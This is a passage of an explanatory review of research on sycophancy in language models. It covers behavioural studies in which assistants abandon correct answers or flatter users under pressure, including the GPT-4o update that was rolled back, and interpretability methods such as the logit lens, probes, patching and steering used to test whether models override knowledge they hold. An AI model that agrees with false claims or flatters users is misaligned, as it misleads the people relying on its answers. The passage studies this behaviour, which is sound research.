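# Sycophancy and Suppressed Knowledge: What Happens Inside a Language Model That Agrees With a False Claim

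## What the claim says and how researchers look inside a model

In research on language models, sycophancy means a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. One form is easy to check because the question has a known answer. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a multiple-choice science question whose correct option is (D), helium. A chat model that sees only the question picks (D). When the researchers ask the same question but add the user remark "I believe the answer is (B)", the model picks (B), hydrogen.

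A model shows sycophantic agreement when it switches from a correct answer to a wrong one because the user stated or implied disagreement. In the plain run, the model processes the question alone, and in the opinion run, it processes the same question with the user's false opinion in the prompt. Sometimes the user gives only content-free pushback, such as "Are you sure?", without offering an alternative answer.

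A common reading of such cases is that the model still has the right answer while it agrees. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes sycophancy as an override of learned knowledge in the network's deeper layers. This reading involves three separate questions. Did the model work out "helium" during the opinion run? If so, is "helium" still in its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) when it writes (B)? And did some signal suppress "helium", one that a researcher could find and switch off?

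The plain run doesn't settle any of this, because it shows only that the model can get from the question to helium. Wang and colleagues rely on this kind of evidence when they infer from high accuracy on plain questions that models "know" the answers. But the opinion run is a separate computation on a different text, so the model may not have found the answer that time.

"Know" and "represent" have functional meanings in this literature. A model knows a fact if it gets the fact right when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward another answer. An activation represents an answer if the answer can be worked out from it, though a more demanding definition also requires the model's later steps to use it. Neither term implies belief or awareness. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) applies the functional test by defining sycophancy strictly, as agreement with a claim that the model knows to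 be false. Its examples include only facts that a model judges correctly, since a model may agree with a false claim about an unfamiliar fact because it doesn't know the answer.

### Sycophancy as a behaviour

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found four forms of sycophancy. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They answered less accurately when the user hinted at a wrong answer, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure". When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often accepted the attribution, although they could name the right poet when asked. They also backed down when the user objected without giving a reason. GPT-4 correctly gave China as the largest rice producer of 2020,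 then apologised and switched to India after the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in human preference data, the records of which of two responses people liked better. Developers use these records to train assistants. In 15,000 comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. However, no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

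Later work suggests that this explanation, in which human raters taught models to flatter, is incomplete at best. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the responses in three preference datasets were and found that the preferred and rejected responses most often tied. Preferred responses were more agreeable somewhat more often than they were less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset and 1.5 in another, and the gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open model families from the base model, which has learned only to predict text, through post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with imitation of sample responses, followed by preference training. By the end of the imitation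 stage, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions, and preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. There is a separate dispute over whether a model that agrees is seeking approval, playing a character or treating the user's claim as evidence.

The behaviour drew wide public attention in April 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes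 together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but trials with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

Models in 2026 still give way under pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations in which a simulated user presses the model over five messages. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the designers wrote two versions of every scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. A language model did the scoring. The failures also include undeserved praise and one-sided advice. The failure closest to the helium case,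 in which a model drops a supported position because the user insists, occurred in 33% of the conversations on average.

Pulipaka and colleagues also found that instructing GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its failures from 27.4% to 3.1%. This result fits equally well with a model that has the answer but withholds it and a model that looks the answer up differently when told to be careful. Testing the model from outside can't easily distinguish the two.

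### Layers, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model of the usual design, the transformer, cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position gets a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the vector passes up through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the open model that Chen and colleagues analyse most closely, has 32 of them. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it:

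new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Each position in the text has its own running total, called the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, what an early layer writes can stay there for a much later layer to use, though a later layer can also write something that cancels it.

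An attention head copies information from some positions to others. At the current position, it computes a set of weights over the positions up to that point, takes a weighted mix of vectors derived from them, and adds the mix to the current residual stream. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. Information moves between positions only through these heads, so for the user's "(B)" to affect the answer, heads must carry it from the user's sentence to the place where the model produces its answer, either directly or through intermediate positions.

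In the helium case that place is the last token of the prompt. Chen and colleagues end both prompts with the unfinished reply "I believe the answer is (", so the next token should be the answer's letter. A final matrix turns the residual stream at that last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. D has the highest probability in the plain run and B has the highest in the opinion run, so the two runs must have diverged in an earlier layer.

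### Five tools, applied to the helium question

**The logit lens** takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and sends it straight through the model's output step, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Wang and colleagues write it as

p = softmax(W · Norm(h))

where h is the vector at the chosen layer, Norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the output matrix. Chen and colleagues compare only the four answer letters, so a letter with no advantage gets a probability of 0.25. Applied to the opinion run layer by layer, the lens yields one curve for D and one for B. If D climbed well above 0.25 and then fell as B rose, that would be good evidence that the model had been heading for helium and changed course.

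A flat curve for D supports a much weaker conclusion. The lens picks up only information that is already in the format of the output matrix. Information such as "the user prefers the second option" could be in the residual stream and influence every later layer without raising the score of B. Chen and colleagues raise this point about the user's opinion, and it holds for helium too.

**A linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations, in essence by taking a weighted sum of their numbers. Researchers run the model on many questions, save the activation at one chosen place, and label each activation with the correct answer. They train the probe on these examples and test it on questions not used in training. Its score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, such as chance or the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels, which Chen and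 colleagues use. For yes-or-no properties, many papers report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If a probe reads D from the last position of the opinion run while the model writes (B), the correct answer is present there in the sense that it can be extracted, but the model may not use it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) note in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to produce it. If the model has already written (D) earlier in the same conversation, the probe may have found only a record of that letter. A failed probe doesn't show that the answer is absent, since the answer may be at another position or in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

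Unlike the lens and the probe, **activation patching** changes the model's activations during a run. The researcher runs the plain prompt and saves the vector at, say, the last position after layer 14. The researcher then runs the prompt with the opinion, replaces the vector at the same spot with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. If the answer goes back to D, the difference between the two runs at that spot affects the answer.

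Chen and colleagues score the recovery with the logit of D minus the logit of B, which one can call Δ:

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ opinion) / (Δ plain − Δ opinion)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Δ is +4 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run. If the patch raises the opinion run's Δ to +1, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference. The same procedure works on the output of a single attention head, which greatly narrows the search.

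Patching has two limitations. Near the top of the network, the saved vector already contains the finished answer, so patching in the whole vector there restores D more or less automatically and tells us little about where the error began. The second limitation affects the claim about hidden knowledge. Because the patch brings helium in from the plain run, its success can't show that helium was already somewhere in the opinion run.

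**Ablation** removes part of a model's computation. Researchers set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or project out a direction, which means subtracting the part of an activation that points along a chosen vector. For the helium question, they could ablate a head that seems to carry the user's "(B)" and check whether the answer returns to D. If it does, the agreement depended on that head. Because ablation doesn't insert helium from outside, the model must have reached that answer from its own weights and the prompt. But it may have done so only because the ablation removed the opinion's influence, and may never have worked out the answer in the unablated run with the opinion.

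The ablated part may also serve other functions. Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 weights in each of two open models for their contribution to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. These were about one in ten million of the weights eligible for removal. Sycophancy fell and general performance stayed about the same, but the models also became less likely to accept information from reliable sources, including corrections when they were wrong.

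**Steering** adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Yang and colleagues build their vector from pairs of texts that differ only in the last token, with one ending in the letter that agrees with the user and the other in the letter that disagrees. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction for agreement. They check that this direction can both increase and reduce sycophancy. In the helium case, a researcher would subtract it during the opinion run and check whether the answer returns to D.

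Successful steering gives researchers a useful way to control the behaviour. It does not establish that the unsteered model moves along this direction when it agrees, because a large enough push can produce the same output through a different mechanism. A vector that only makes the model disagree with the user would also move it off B, even if the model didn't know the answer. Its answers would then be spread among A, C and D, and some would be correct by chance. Steering is evidence of recovered knowledge only if the model picks D, the correct answer, more often than the rates of A and C would lead us to expect from guessing.

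### Three internal stories behind the same wrong answer

Researchers use "override" loosely for almost any case in which a model's output agrees with a user but contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Strictly, it means that the correct answer leads at an intermediate stage and another answer then overtakes it. In the opinion run, this means that helium leads for a while before hydrogen overtakes it.

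In biased retrieval, the user's opinion directs the selection of an answer from the start, so the model never favours the correct answer, helium, in that run. Chen and colleagues argue for this account. In their plain runs, heads in the later layers move information from the correct option to the last position. In their opinion runs, a signal about the user's preference reaches the last position several layers earlier, and the later heads then move information from the wrong option instead. On this account, the later heads never move helium's information to the last position, so it doesn't compete with the wrong answer there.

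The results of Wang and colleagues point the same way, despite their paper's title. They report that when the prompt includes the opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". That is hard to reconcile with an override in the strict sense, although their curves come from the logit lens and share its limits. Different kinds of pressure may also work differently inside the same model. Chen and colleagues find a largely different set of heads under content-free pushback. These heads seem to suppress the model's earlier answer, which sounds more like displacement.

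Erasure means that the correct answer is no longer present in an activation, whereas an overridden answer could still be fully readable in the residual stream without affecting the output. A claim of erasure always concerns a particular place. For example, helium might be gone from the last position and still be readable at the tokens of option (D), where the word appears in the prompt.

| Story | Logit lens on the opinion run | Probe for the correct answer |
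|---|---|---|
| Override | D leads at some middle layer, then B overtakes it | Should find D at least while D leads |
| Biased retrieval | D never leads | Could go either way |
| Erasure | B leads at the end | No better than chance at the place in question, even with stronger probes |

The middle row causes most of the confusion. A probe that finds helium in the opinion run is evidence against erasure at that spot, but it doesn't prove override, though people readily take it that way. Under biased retrieval, the model may well also carry a readable trace of helium that was never close to being its answer. The difference affects where a repair would have to act. If a late signal displaces a settled answer, removing that signal should bring the answer back. If the opinion has already misdirected the search, a repair has to act before retrieval begins. If the answer is gone from an activation,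 the model will have to get it again from somewhere else.

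## Setting up a case where the model knows the answer and the user is wrong

Override, biased retrieval and erasure are possible explanations of what happens to a correct answer that the model could have given. To tell them apart, researchers need questions the model can answer correctly, a user who is wrong about them, and a pair of prompts that differ only in the user's opinion. If the prompts also had different formatting instructions, for example, a difference between the two runs might come from those instructions rather than the user's opinion.

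The model's first answer has to be correct, because a count of all changed answers would include cases where the model was right to change. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model gives up a correct answer even though the user offered no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence.

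### Three ways to contradict the model

In the single-turn format, the user gives the question and their opinion together, before the model has answered. In a multi-turn rebuttal, the model first answers (D), helium, and the user then replies, "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)." In content-free pushback, the user also objects after the model answers but doesn't suggest an alternative, so to switch, the model has to come up with a wrong answer itself. In both multi-turn formats, the model's correct answer is part of the input for its second response.

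These formats produce different amounts of agreement. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions for which it had passed several knowledge tests. A single-turn opinion flipped its answers to 32.8% of these questions, and content-free pushback flipped 38.6%. Pushback flipped only 10.7% in Mistral-7B and 0.8% in Gemma-2-9B. In all three models, a rebuttal that named an answer changed the model's answer more often than a single-turn opinion did.

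How often a model gives in to a stated opinion doesn't predict how often it gives in to a challenge, either. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked commercial models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories and then applied different kinds of pressure. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without pressure, but a mild challenge that named no verdict added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13.1 points and the challenge added 21.7. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. The correlation was higher when the researchers asked for a yes or no instead of a free reply, so the lack of correlation depends partly on how the model has to answer.

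Multi-turn formats also need a control, because models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked twice. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that a plain request to double-check made six small open models abandon 10.3% of their correct answers. To control for this effect, Huang and Zhang replay each conversation with only the user's challenge deleted, and subtract the rate at which the model changes its answer in that replay.

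### How often models agree with a wrong opinion

Wang and colleagues tested seven open models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In their opinion prompt, they put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before the question, always giving the user one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

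These rates include questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate sycophantic agreement in the strict sense. Even a model that ignored the user would sometimes choose the user's option. If it answered 60% of questions correctly, about a third of its wrong answers, or 13% of all answers, would match the user's by coincidence.

Models also agreed more when the prompt presented an opinion as the user's own ("I believe") than when it attributed the same opinion to someone else ("they believe"). Wang and colleagues put the average difference at 13.6 points, though the rates in their appendix tables imply about 16. Both versions also described the speaker's level of expertise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the phrases themselves.

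It's less clear how much of the agreement depends on having a speaker. Hu and Qu inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer between a model's first and second attempts. When the lines named no speaker ("The answer is B"), the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. Attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered this to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. When the lines asserted an option that didn't exist, the figure was only 15.2%. Hu and Qu were studying pressure from peers rather than users, and six repetitions is a lot, but *Not One Belief* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by separating "I think you are wrong" from the answer the user proposes. For short factual answers, the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect. An opinion run therefore tests the effect of putting a wrong answer in the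 prompt as well as the effect of a user believing it.

### The dispute over authority

One would expect a professor's opinion to carry more weight than a beginner's. Wang and colleagues found almost no such effect. They report that claimed expertise shifted agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, and they conclude that an opinion triggers sycophancy whatever authority the user claims. (Their own table shows a somewhat larger shift for one model, Pythia, whose agreement rose from 51.3% with a beginner to 58.5% with an expert.)

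Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found the opposite on medical licensing questions. They report that when a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong option, accuracy on questions each model had answered correctly without a hint was 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The same wrong hint from a first-year medical student had little effect. The paper compares these figures with a baseline of roughly 60%, which must be accuracy on all questions, since accuracy on the questions selected this way starts at 100%. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but it is large whether measured from 60% or 100%.

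The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the opinion | Before the question | After the question and its options |
| Speaker | The user ("I"), with a separate third-person test | A third person |
| Sign of expertise | Descriptions of beginner, intermediate or advanced skill | Ranks from first-year medical student to board-certified physician |
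| Subject matter | 57 academic subjects | Medicine, matching the speaker's training |

Joswin and colleagues attribute the conflict to three of these differences. They argue that professional titles carry a social authority that descriptions of skill lack, that Wang's experts often came from a field unrelated to the question, and that models may give less weight to first-person claims because any user can make them. They did not test these explanations by changing one feature at a time.

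The best evidence on grammatical person is in Wang's tables. When users called themselves advanced rather than beginners, Llama and Qwen agreed with them slightly less often. When the speaker was described in the third person, the same change raised agreement from 23.9% to 35.3% in Llama and from 23.5% to 34.1% in Qwen, although the opinion still came before the question and the speaker still had no professional title. Third-person agreement barely changed in OPT and fell in Falcon. Still, the results suggest that "expertise has no effect" holds mainly for users who describe their own expertise. They also complicate the idea that models discount first-person claims. The models agreed with the first-person speaker more often overall, and in some models only the response to stated expertise was weaker.

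In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it increased agreement in all five models of about 8 billion parameters, by up to 9.9 points. This could help explain why Joswin's hints were so effective, but not why a physician's hint did more damage than a student's, because the experiment did not compare high-ranking with low-ranking speakers.

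The effect of rank itself has support beyond one dataset. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested eleven models on mathematics, law and medicine, and found that wrong endorsements generally did more harm as the endorser's rank rose. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical questions, the loss grew from 1.9 points with a first-year student to 35.6 with a physician. There were exceptions, such as algebra questions, where the same model lost more with a high-school pupil's wrong hint than with an undergraduate's. The paper shares two authors with the Joswin study and uses the same design, with a third-person speaker placed after the question and matched to the subject, so it repeats the finding without showing which feature is responsible.

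Kumar and Chopra (2026) come closer to an independent test in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The source was more persuasive than the user in most of the eight models, and in seven of them it flipped between 45% and 88% of initially correct trivia answers. More authoritative descriptions of the source generally produced more flips. So models do respond to authority, at least when it belongs to someone or something other than the user. None of these experiments varied professional titles or a matching subject alone, so we don't know whether either contributes separately.

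### Why one correct answer doesn't prove knowledge

Joswin and colleagues count a question as known if the model answers it correctly once without a hint. On a four-option test, some of those answers will be lucky. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, knows a fraction k of the answers, and spreads its guesses evenly over the four options on the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.60, so k ≈ 0.47

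The model knows the answers to 47% of the questions and guesses on the other 53%. A quarter of its guesses, or about 13% of all questions, are correct, so it answers about 60% of the questions correctly. About 22% of the questions it appears to know (13 of every 60) are therefore lucky guesses.

Real models don't guess evenly. They may prefer a certain letter, or know enough to rule out some options. If a model could always narrow an unknown question down to two options, the same 60% accuracy would mean that it knew only 20% of the answers and that two thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The 22% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any particular model.

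The problem gets worse once researchers keep only the questions where the model's answer flips. If a wrong opinion flipped 80% of the lucky answers but only 30% of the known ones, lucky answers would rise from 22% of the apparently known questions to 43% of the flipped ones. The model had no knowledge to suppress on the questions it guessed correctly, so a study that averaged over all the flipped questions would mix suppressed knowledge with changed guesses.

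### Swapping the options and asking again

Chen and colleagues use a stricter test. They start with 2,476 MMLU questions from 15 scientific, medical and engineering subjects, and each question must pass four screens. First, the model must answer correctly in the plain run. The researchers then make two kinds of swap, repeating both for each of the three wrong options.

A label swap exchanges two letters but leaves the answer texts in place. Helium remains fourth in the list but is now labeled B, so the model must prefer B to D. A content swap exchanges the texts but leaves the letters in place. Helium moves to second position, next to the letter B, and the model must again prefer B to D. In the final screen, stating at least one of the three wrong options as the user's opinion must make the model prefer that option to the correct answer.

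A model that picks D out of habit fails these tests. If it guessed at random and independently each time, it would pass the first three screens with a probability of 1/4 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 256. But the choices aren't independent, so a model with a vague leaning toward the word "helium" would pick it after every swap and pass, whether or not it had good grounds for the leaning. Chen and colleagues describe the surviving questions as ones the model "demonstrably knows", which is a little too strong, because the swaps show that the model tracks the content of the correct option but not how firmly it prefers that option.

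Repeated sampling addresses that gap. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so asking the same question many times shows how consistently the model gives an answer. Huang and Zhang collected 21 answers to each moral question. Even if all 21 agree, the model could still give a different answer up to about 13% of the time, since (1 − 0.13)²¹ is roughly 0.05. More samples would lower that limit. Consistency alone doesn't show knowledge, because a model can give the same wrong answer 21 times. But a question that the model answers correctly every time, including after the swaps, is a much better candidate than one it answered correctly once.

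Chen and colleagues repeat part of their analysis on TriviaQA, a set of free-form trivia questions. Without answer options, a model can't get a quarter of the questions right by picking letters at random.

### The effect of keeping only the flipped questions

In the final step, researchers discard every question where the model kept its correct answer, which biases the sample even after screening for knowledge. Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. If an opinion lowers Δ by 3 on every question, a question that starts at +1 ends at −2 and flips, while one that starts at +4 ends at +1 and doesn't. The opinion had the same effect on both, but researchers keep only the first, where the model was less certain to begin with.

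Chen and colleagues set no minimum for Δ in the plain run. For each question, they also choose the wrong option that produces the strongest shift, which will often be the one the model was already closest to choosing. Llama's answer never flipped under a single-turn opinion on two thirds of the questions it passed, so the main analysis excludes them. If the layer-by-layer evidence shows that the correct answer is weak during the opinion run, that may be partly because it was already weak in the plain run.

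Data on confidence suggest that this concern is real but not a complete explanation. Huang and Zhang compared questions on which a model's answers were split, with at least 4 of 21 in the minority, with questions on which all 21 agreed. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on the split questions. But for the three models that opinions moved most, the unanimous questions accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. In Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion changed the verdict on unanimous questions 17.5 points more often than the control did. The questions were about moral judgements without an agreed truth, so the result concerns certainty rather than knowledge.

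Hu and Qu, whose questions did have correct answers, found a smaller difference. The unattributed wrong answer flipped 77.3% of the correct answers to which a model had initially given a probability below 0.9, compared with 66.5% of correct answers overall. Six repetitions of a wrong answer may be enough to change confident answers too, whereas Huang and Zhang's single sentence mostly changed uncertain ones.

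So confident answers do flip, and researchers could study them separately. They could also match each flipped question with an unflipped one that had the same Δ in the plain run, and compare the model's activations on the two. Any remaining difference could not be explained by how strongly the model initially favoured the correct answer.

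## How the favoured answer changes from layer to layer

If a model overrides a correct answer in the strict sense, the logit lens should show that answer leading in some middle layer of the opinion run and then falling behind in later layers. Researchers first reported a similar pattern in 2023, in models that were copying mistakes from examples rather than agreeing with a user.

### Models that copy false examples

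Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task and then a new case to classify. The labels on the examples were all correct in one version and wrong in a consistent way in the other. For instance, a prompt for a toy task might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then ask about beet. The main experiments covered 11 models and 14 text datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story.

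With 40 false examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it picked the label that fitted the false pattern about twice as often as it did without examples, so its errors weren't just random.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read off an answer at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. In GPT-J, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. From there, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones, so the model did better on false examples if the researchers cut it off after layer 16. They also tried removing only the attention heads or only the feed-forward blocks after that layer:

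| GPT-J, average accuracy | False examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Everything after layer 16 removed | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Only later attention heads removed | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Only later feed-forward blocks removed | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came from removing the heads. The researchers used the toy task to pick the five heads that attended most strongly to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. Setting these five heads to zero shrank the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect. On the toy task, the chosen heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's.

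For GPT-J, this is decent evidence of override in the strict sense. If accuracy falls from 47.7% at layer 16 to 37.4% at the end, then in at least one case in ten the lens gives the right answer at layer 16 and the full model gets it wrong. ("Right" here involves a correction for the model's general bias toward certain labels. In two-label tasks, an answer counts as right if the correct label gets more than its median probability across the dataset.)

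The effect is much weaker in some other models. Removing the late layers raised accuracy with false examples from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where the gain is within the margin of error. The effect also depends on the prompt's wording. Halawi and colleagues found the rise and fall in ten of the 15 prompt formats they tried on one sentiment dataset. They also found that stopping at the layer where the curves separate improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct, so false labels can't be the only reason that late layers reduce accuracy.

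A bigger problem with applying the result to sycophancy is that this task makes the model do much of the work of finding the right answer before it can give the wrong one. To copy the false pattern, the model has to work out that beet belongs with tomato and kale, because otherwise it can't tell which wrong label to use. When a user says "I believe the answer is (B)", the model can copy the letter without working on the question at all. An early lead for the correct answer is much less likely in that case, and would have to be shown separately.

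### The decision score in Llama-3.1-8B

Wang and colleagues provide some of that evidence in their analysis of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each layer, they use the logit lens to get logits for the four answer letters, and then convert the logit l of each option x into a decision score:

DS(x) = (l(x) − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit + ε)

The constant ε is one billionth and only prevents division by zero. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 4 and 1, then C scores (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. A scores 0.25, B scores 1 and D scores 0.

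The formula stretches every set of logits to the same range, so it discards the strength of the preference. Logits of 2.01, 2.04, 2.03 and 2.00 give the same four scores, although a model with those logits is nearly indifferent. A high score at a single layer doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer. The score is more useful for comparing the plain run and the opinion run at the same layer.

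In Llama, the two runs look alike in layers 1 to 10, and neither strongly favours the correct answer or the user's answer. They diverge at around layers 16 to 19, as the plain run begins to favour the correct answer and the opinion run the user's answer. From about layer 19, the user's answer dominates in the opinion run. Qwen shows a similar pattern, with the shift at about layer 22.

In the opinion run, the curve for the correct answer never rises to a strong preference, so there is no strong preference for the opinion to override. Wang and colleagues write that opinion cues "prevent the emergence of fact-based preferences" that would develop in the plain run, and this description fits the curves. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the process a "gradual override" and a "structural override of learned knowledge", which the curves don't support. The word "overridden" in their title therefore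 has a looser sense, that the model follows the opinion despite knowledge it shows on other occasions.

The curves don't rule out strict override on some questions. The paper doesn't mention limiting them to questions where Llama knew the answer and then switched, so they presumably also average over questions where it never knew the answer or resisted the user. If the correct answer took the lead and lost it on a minority of questions, the average could easily hide that. Separate curves for the questions where Llama knew the answer and then switched would be a better test.

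### When the two runs differ most

The decision score covers only four letters. For a broader comparison, Wang and colleagues apply the lens to both runs and measure how far apart the resulting probability distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities of token t in the plain run and the opinion run, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical. In Llama, it stays negligible through the early and middle layers, then rises sharply and peaks near layer 23, according to Wang and colleagues. Since the decision scores shift at around layer 19, they infer two stages, in which the output preference changes first and a deeper change in the model's representations follows.

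The peak's location is uncertain, because the section on patching puts it at layer 32, Llama's last. A separate comparison of first-person and third-person opinions also shows almost no divergence until about layer 24 and the highest values at the end. Layer 23 may be roughly where the steep rise begins.

The delay could also occur without a second stage, because the divergence depends on how much of the lens's probability the four letters hold. In an invented example, they together hold only 1% in a middle layer. If D has 0.7% and B has 0.1% in the plain run, and the opinion run reverses them, the divergence is only about 0.012. Near the output, where the letters hold almost all the probability, the same reversal with 70% and 10% gives about 1.17, a hundred times as much. The preference among the letters changes equally in both cases. Since both of Wang's measures come from the logit lens,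 the later rise can't establish a deeper change that the decision score missed.

### Swapping activations at the last layer

To test whether the late layers cause the wrong answer, Wang and colleagues patched activations in both directions at the layer where they found the peak divergence. For this experiment, that was layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. When they put the plain run's activation into the opinion run, Llama's agreement with the user "dropped 36%". When they put the opinion run's activation into the plain run, agreement rose to 47%. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

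That conclusion is correct but nearly guaranteed for any patch so close to the output, since at most one of Llama's 32 layers remains after the swap. The results are similar to what we would expect if the patch had simply carried the answer across. Without any patching, Llama agreed with self-described beginners 48.7% of the time, close to the 47% in the patched plain run. If the 36% is a drop in percentage points from a similar level, agreement fell to between 11% and 13%, which is about how often a model that ignores the user would agree by coincidence.

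Swapping activations at each layer from 10 to 20 would help locate where the model changes to the user's answer. If a plain-run activation from layer 15 restored the correct answer, that would show that the change happens before the later layers, since they could still have brought the user's answer back but didn't.

Wang and colleagues use the same last layer to explain why a user's claimed expertise had so little effect on agreement. They collect activations for beginner, intermediate and advanced speakers and reduce them with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. In Llama, the average vectors for the three levels point almost the same way, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. They conclude that the model doesn't encode expertise.

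The paper's data on third-person speakers suggest that this test isn't sensitive enough. Llama agreed more often with third-person experts than with third-person beginners, so it must distinguish the two somewhere. Yet the average vectors for third-person speakers also cluster together at layer 32, whatever the speaker's expertise. Either the reduced vectors leave out the relevant difference, or expertise had its effect in earlier layers and was barely detectable by the last one.

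### Does the pattern disappear in larger models?

Wang's two models have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, applies the logit lens to three models, the largest of which has 70 billion. The user names a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" At each layer, Pandey records the log-odds between the model's two possible replies, which in effect are that the user is wrong and that the user is right. He then separates the trials in which the model finally disagreed with the user from those in which it agreed:

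gap at a layer = average log-odds when the model disagrees − average log-odds when it agrees

If this gap is larger in an earlier layer than at the end, Pandey reports the excess as a percentage of the final gap. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap is 20.12 in an earlier layer and 8.87 at the end, so the excess is 127%.

| Model | Largest gap | Gap at the last layer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12, at layer 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
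| Mistral-7B | 6.60, at layer 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
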